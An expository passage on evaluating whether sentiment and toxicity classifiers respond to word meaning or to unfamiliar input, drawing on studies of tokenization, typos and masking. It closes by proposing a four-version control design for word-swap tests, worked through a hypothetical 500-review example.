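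Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how text is split into tokens. On six general question sets, a larger Llama model with ten solved examples in its prompt lost only about 2 to 7 points when the whole question was re-split, whereas a swap affects one word. Llama is a text generator, so the size of the effect in masked language models remains uncertain.

In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) compared the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors for pairs of words with a similarity score based on WordNet. Words that BERT splits into pieces are usually rare, so they also ran the comparison on words from a limited frequency range. For nouns with one sense, the correlation was 0.52 when BERT split neither word, 0.47 when it split one and 0.44 when it split both. For nouns with several senses, splitting did not lower the correlation.

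Even this comparison doesn't fully separate splitting from rarity. Among nouns with one sense, words in pairs that BERT left whole were still about four times as frequent as words in pairs where it split both. The study also found that two split words tend to have a higher cosine similarity than two whole ones, so a tester who uses a similarity threshold to select distant words will reject more of the split ones.

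Misspellings have a larger effect. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) changed one letter at a time and compared each word's vector before and after the change. For example, they changed "contenders" to "contelders", which BERT splits into "con", "tel" and "ders" instead of "contender" and "s". Even with 100 words of context, the correlation averaged only about 0.5 for words that were originally a single token. The vectors of words that were already split into many pieces changed much less.

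Typos can change labels too. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the most influential word of each film-review sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least influential word lowered it only to 91.7%. But a typo can make a key word unrecognisable, so part of this loss may occur because the typo in effect deletes the word.

A tester can isolate the effect of splitting a word by giving the classifier the original word in smaller pieces, such as "grip" and "ping" for "gripping", if the vocabulary contains them. The text and its meaning stay the same, so any change of label comes from the split.

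### How much text can disappear before the label changes?

Replacing words with blanks shows how differently two models can respond to unfamiliar text. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, using about 200 texts for each model and dataset. They ranked the tokens in each text by importance, then replaced them one after another with the marker for an unknown word, starting with the most important, until the label changed.

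| Dataset | Average share masked, BERT | Average share masked, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50.9% | 54.5% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 69.6% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 89.7% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 32.2% | 27.8% | 5.5% | 14.0% |

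On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa rarely changed its label, but when it did, it changed after much less masking than BERT. RoBERTa's higher average is misleading because a text whose label never changes counts as 100% masked, and 86% of RoBERTa's texts never changed label. For the average to be 88.2%, the labels of the other texts must have changed after only about 16% of the tokens were masked, since 0.86 × 100 + 0.14 × 16 is about 88. The same calculation for BERT gives about 67%.

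About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged labels were therefore probably right in most cases. BERT changed its label on 91% of the comments. If the sample had the same mix as the full dataset, BERT must have labeled most of the harmless comments toxic, although they contained no new words except the marker. The two models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comments, so a tester could not have predicted this difference from that accuracy.

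The effect of masking doesn't always grow with the number of words masked. In one film review, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from about 99% to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%.

Crothers and colleagues also found that masked texts produce internal vectors unlike those of real texts. In SST-2, where the sampled texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking two tokens was enough to cause this. Single-word tests often use similarly short reviews, so masking even one word may make the input unusual.

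### Making masked text familiar

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a simple case to explain why such predictions are hard to interpret. In their example, BERT is fine-tuned to label single words as positive or negative, then given a mask token. The fine-tuning data contain no masks, so the model can't have learned the answer from them, and its prediction depends largely on the random seed and other choices in the training setup. A masked slot in a review is a milder version of the same problem, because the rest of the review still provides evidence.

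One solution is to include masked texts in fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* refines this by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of tokens, between 0% and 100%, in each text of the other half. This masked fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary performance on 16 datasets. It also fixed a problem with normally fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which often did worse than always picking the most common label when every token was masked.

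The method needs roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed on two artificial datasets. It also produces a new model, so the results may not hold for a classifier already in use. Finally, it makes only the mask token familiar, so the model may still respond erratically to an unfamiliar word such as "soporific".

Masked fine-tuning could also affect the swap results. The training keeps the original label when the key word is hidden, so it rewards the model for guessing the label from the remaining words, including any dataset cues. The model might then be more likely to miss a reversal when "tedious" replaces "gripping". The paper's experiments mask words instead of swapping them, so they don't show whether this happens.

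The tester could also fill the slot with a word generated by a language model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), masks, unknown-word markers and deletions often made text unfamiliar to a Gemma model, while replacements from a generator did not. But a generated word has its own meaning, so it doesn't leave the slot blank.

### A random word in the same position

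Another useful comparison is to put a different new word in the same position. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose random positions in Wikipedia text and used gradients to find the replacement tokens that most disrupted a model's predictions. Each time they accepted a token, they also tried a random one in the same position.

They measured the damage with negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. GPT-2 scored 3.92 on the original text. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, the score rose to 8.52 for random tokens and 11.03 for the chosen ones. Random tokens therefore accounted for 4.60 of the 7.11-point rise, or about 65%. With up to 5% replaced, they accounted for about 61%. Without the random control, a tester would have attributed the whole rise to the careful choice of tokens.

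The chosen tokens harmed prediction more than the random ones in all six models, so the effect depended on which tokens were used, not only on where they were placed. The control doesn't show why, because Chan and colleagues matched the position and number of changes but not the tokens' rarity or grammatical fit. GPT-2 and the other models are text generators, and the study measured how well they predicted text rather than how they labelled it, so its 65% figure doesn't carry over to classifiers, although its design does.

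### Four versions of each review

A word-swap test can use the same idea with a better-matched control. The tester prepares four versions of each review.

| Version | Word in the slot | True label | What the comparison with the original shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "gripping" | Positive | |
| Divergent replacement | "soporific" | Negative | The combined effect of new meaning and unfamiliar input |
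| Control swap | "enthralling" | Positive | The effect of unfamiliar input, if the meaning is the same |
| Masked slot | Mask token | Depends on the rest | The effect of losing the old word, plus any effect of the mask |

1. Choose the slots in advance, in reviews that the model labels correctly, half of them positive and half negative.
2. Choose the divergent word and its control together. Make a list of candidates for each, then take the two that match best in frequency, number of tokens and fit with the neighbouring words. A limit of 0.3 Zipf points keeps the frequencies within a factor of two. White and Arase's bands are too wide for this on their own, since two words in the most common band can differ a hundredfold. The count should be for the exact form, because "grips" and "gripping" differ in frequency.
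3. Ask readers to label both altered reviews and rate how natural they sound, without telling them which is the control. Drop the pair if the control changes the true label.
4. Run all four versions, record each label and the gap between the logits, and compare the divergent replacement with the control review by review.

### When 34% of labels change and 21% would have changed anyway

In a hypothetical test, readers confirm that the divergent replacements reverse the meaning of all 500 reviews and that the controls reverse none. The divergent replacements change 34% of the model's labels, and the controls change 21%.

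| | Control changes the label | Control leaves the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Divergent word changes the label** | 75 | 95 | 170 |
| **Divergent word leaves the label** | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| **Total** | 105 | 395 | 500 |

The difference is 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 17 for paired data, and meaning may explain it. Without the control, a tester would attribute the label changes in all 34% of the reversals to meaning, even though replacing a word without changing the meaning produced more than half as many label changes.

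Masking the key word helps to explain why the controls change 21% of the labels. If masking changed only 12%, the controls would be changing more labels than a blank does, even though they still express the original opinion, so the model wouldn't merely be failing to use them. If masking also changed about 21%, the model might be treating words like "enthralling" as blanks.

Subtracting 21 from 34 is reasonable only if, among other things, unfamiliar input would change equally many labels in both versions. This can be true only on average. In 30 reviews, the control changed the label and the divergent word didn't, so the two words must have had different side effects in at least some texts.

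The subtraction also assumes that the control has the same meaning as the original. If "enthralling" is replaced by a milder word such as "watchable", readers may still find the review positive, but less clearly so. Some of the 21% would then be a response to meaning, and 13 points would underestimate the effect of meaning.

The two effects may also overlap. Suppose unfamiliar input alone would change 21% of the labels after the divergent swap. The new meaning alone might also have changed some of those same labels. If the effects never overlap, meaning alone would change 13% of the labels. If they are independent, it would change 0.13/0.79, or about 16%. If meaning alone would also change every label that unfamiliar input changes, it would change 34%.

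Unfamiliar input can cancel the effect of meaning, but this calculation assumes it never does. A model that tends to answer "negative" on odd text will change its label for more positive reviews and fewer negative ones. In the invented test, the controls might change the label for 36% of the positive reviews and 6% of the negative ones, while the divergent words change it for 46% and 22%. The overall figures are still 21% and 34%, but the difference is 10 points for positive reviews and 16 for negative ones, so the tester should report the two differences separately.

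Any remaining mismatch in frequency between the two words also affects the result. To estimate this effect, the tester can add a second set of controls that are one Zipf point rarer, or a tenth as frequent. Suppose these change 27% of the labels instead of 21%, an increase of 6 percentage points. If the divergent words are on average half a Zipf point rarer than the original controls, rarity explains about 3 percentage points of the 13-point difference between them, leaving 10. If the original controls are rarer by the same amount, the corrected difference is 16.

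Splitting needs a similar correction. If 30% of the divergent words and 10% of the controls have an extra token, and an extra token adds 10 points, the mismatch explains another 2 points. But rare words split most often, so the rarity estimate may already include part of this effect. Subtracting both in full could remove the same points twice.

At 6 points for each tenfold drop in frequency, the divergent words would need to be about 150 times rarer than the controls to account for all 13 points. The words in each pair differ by at most 0.3 Zipf points, or about a factor of two, so rarity alone could not explain the difference unless its effect were far from linear.

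Other mismatches are harder to measure, such as a word that is grammatical but sounds wrong in its sentence. To check for these, the tester can repeat the subtraction using only the pairs whose two versions readers rated equally natural. If the difference stays near 13 points, awkward wording is an unlikely explanation. If it falls to 4, awkward wording may account for most of the original difference, although the smaller set of reviews may also differ in other ways.
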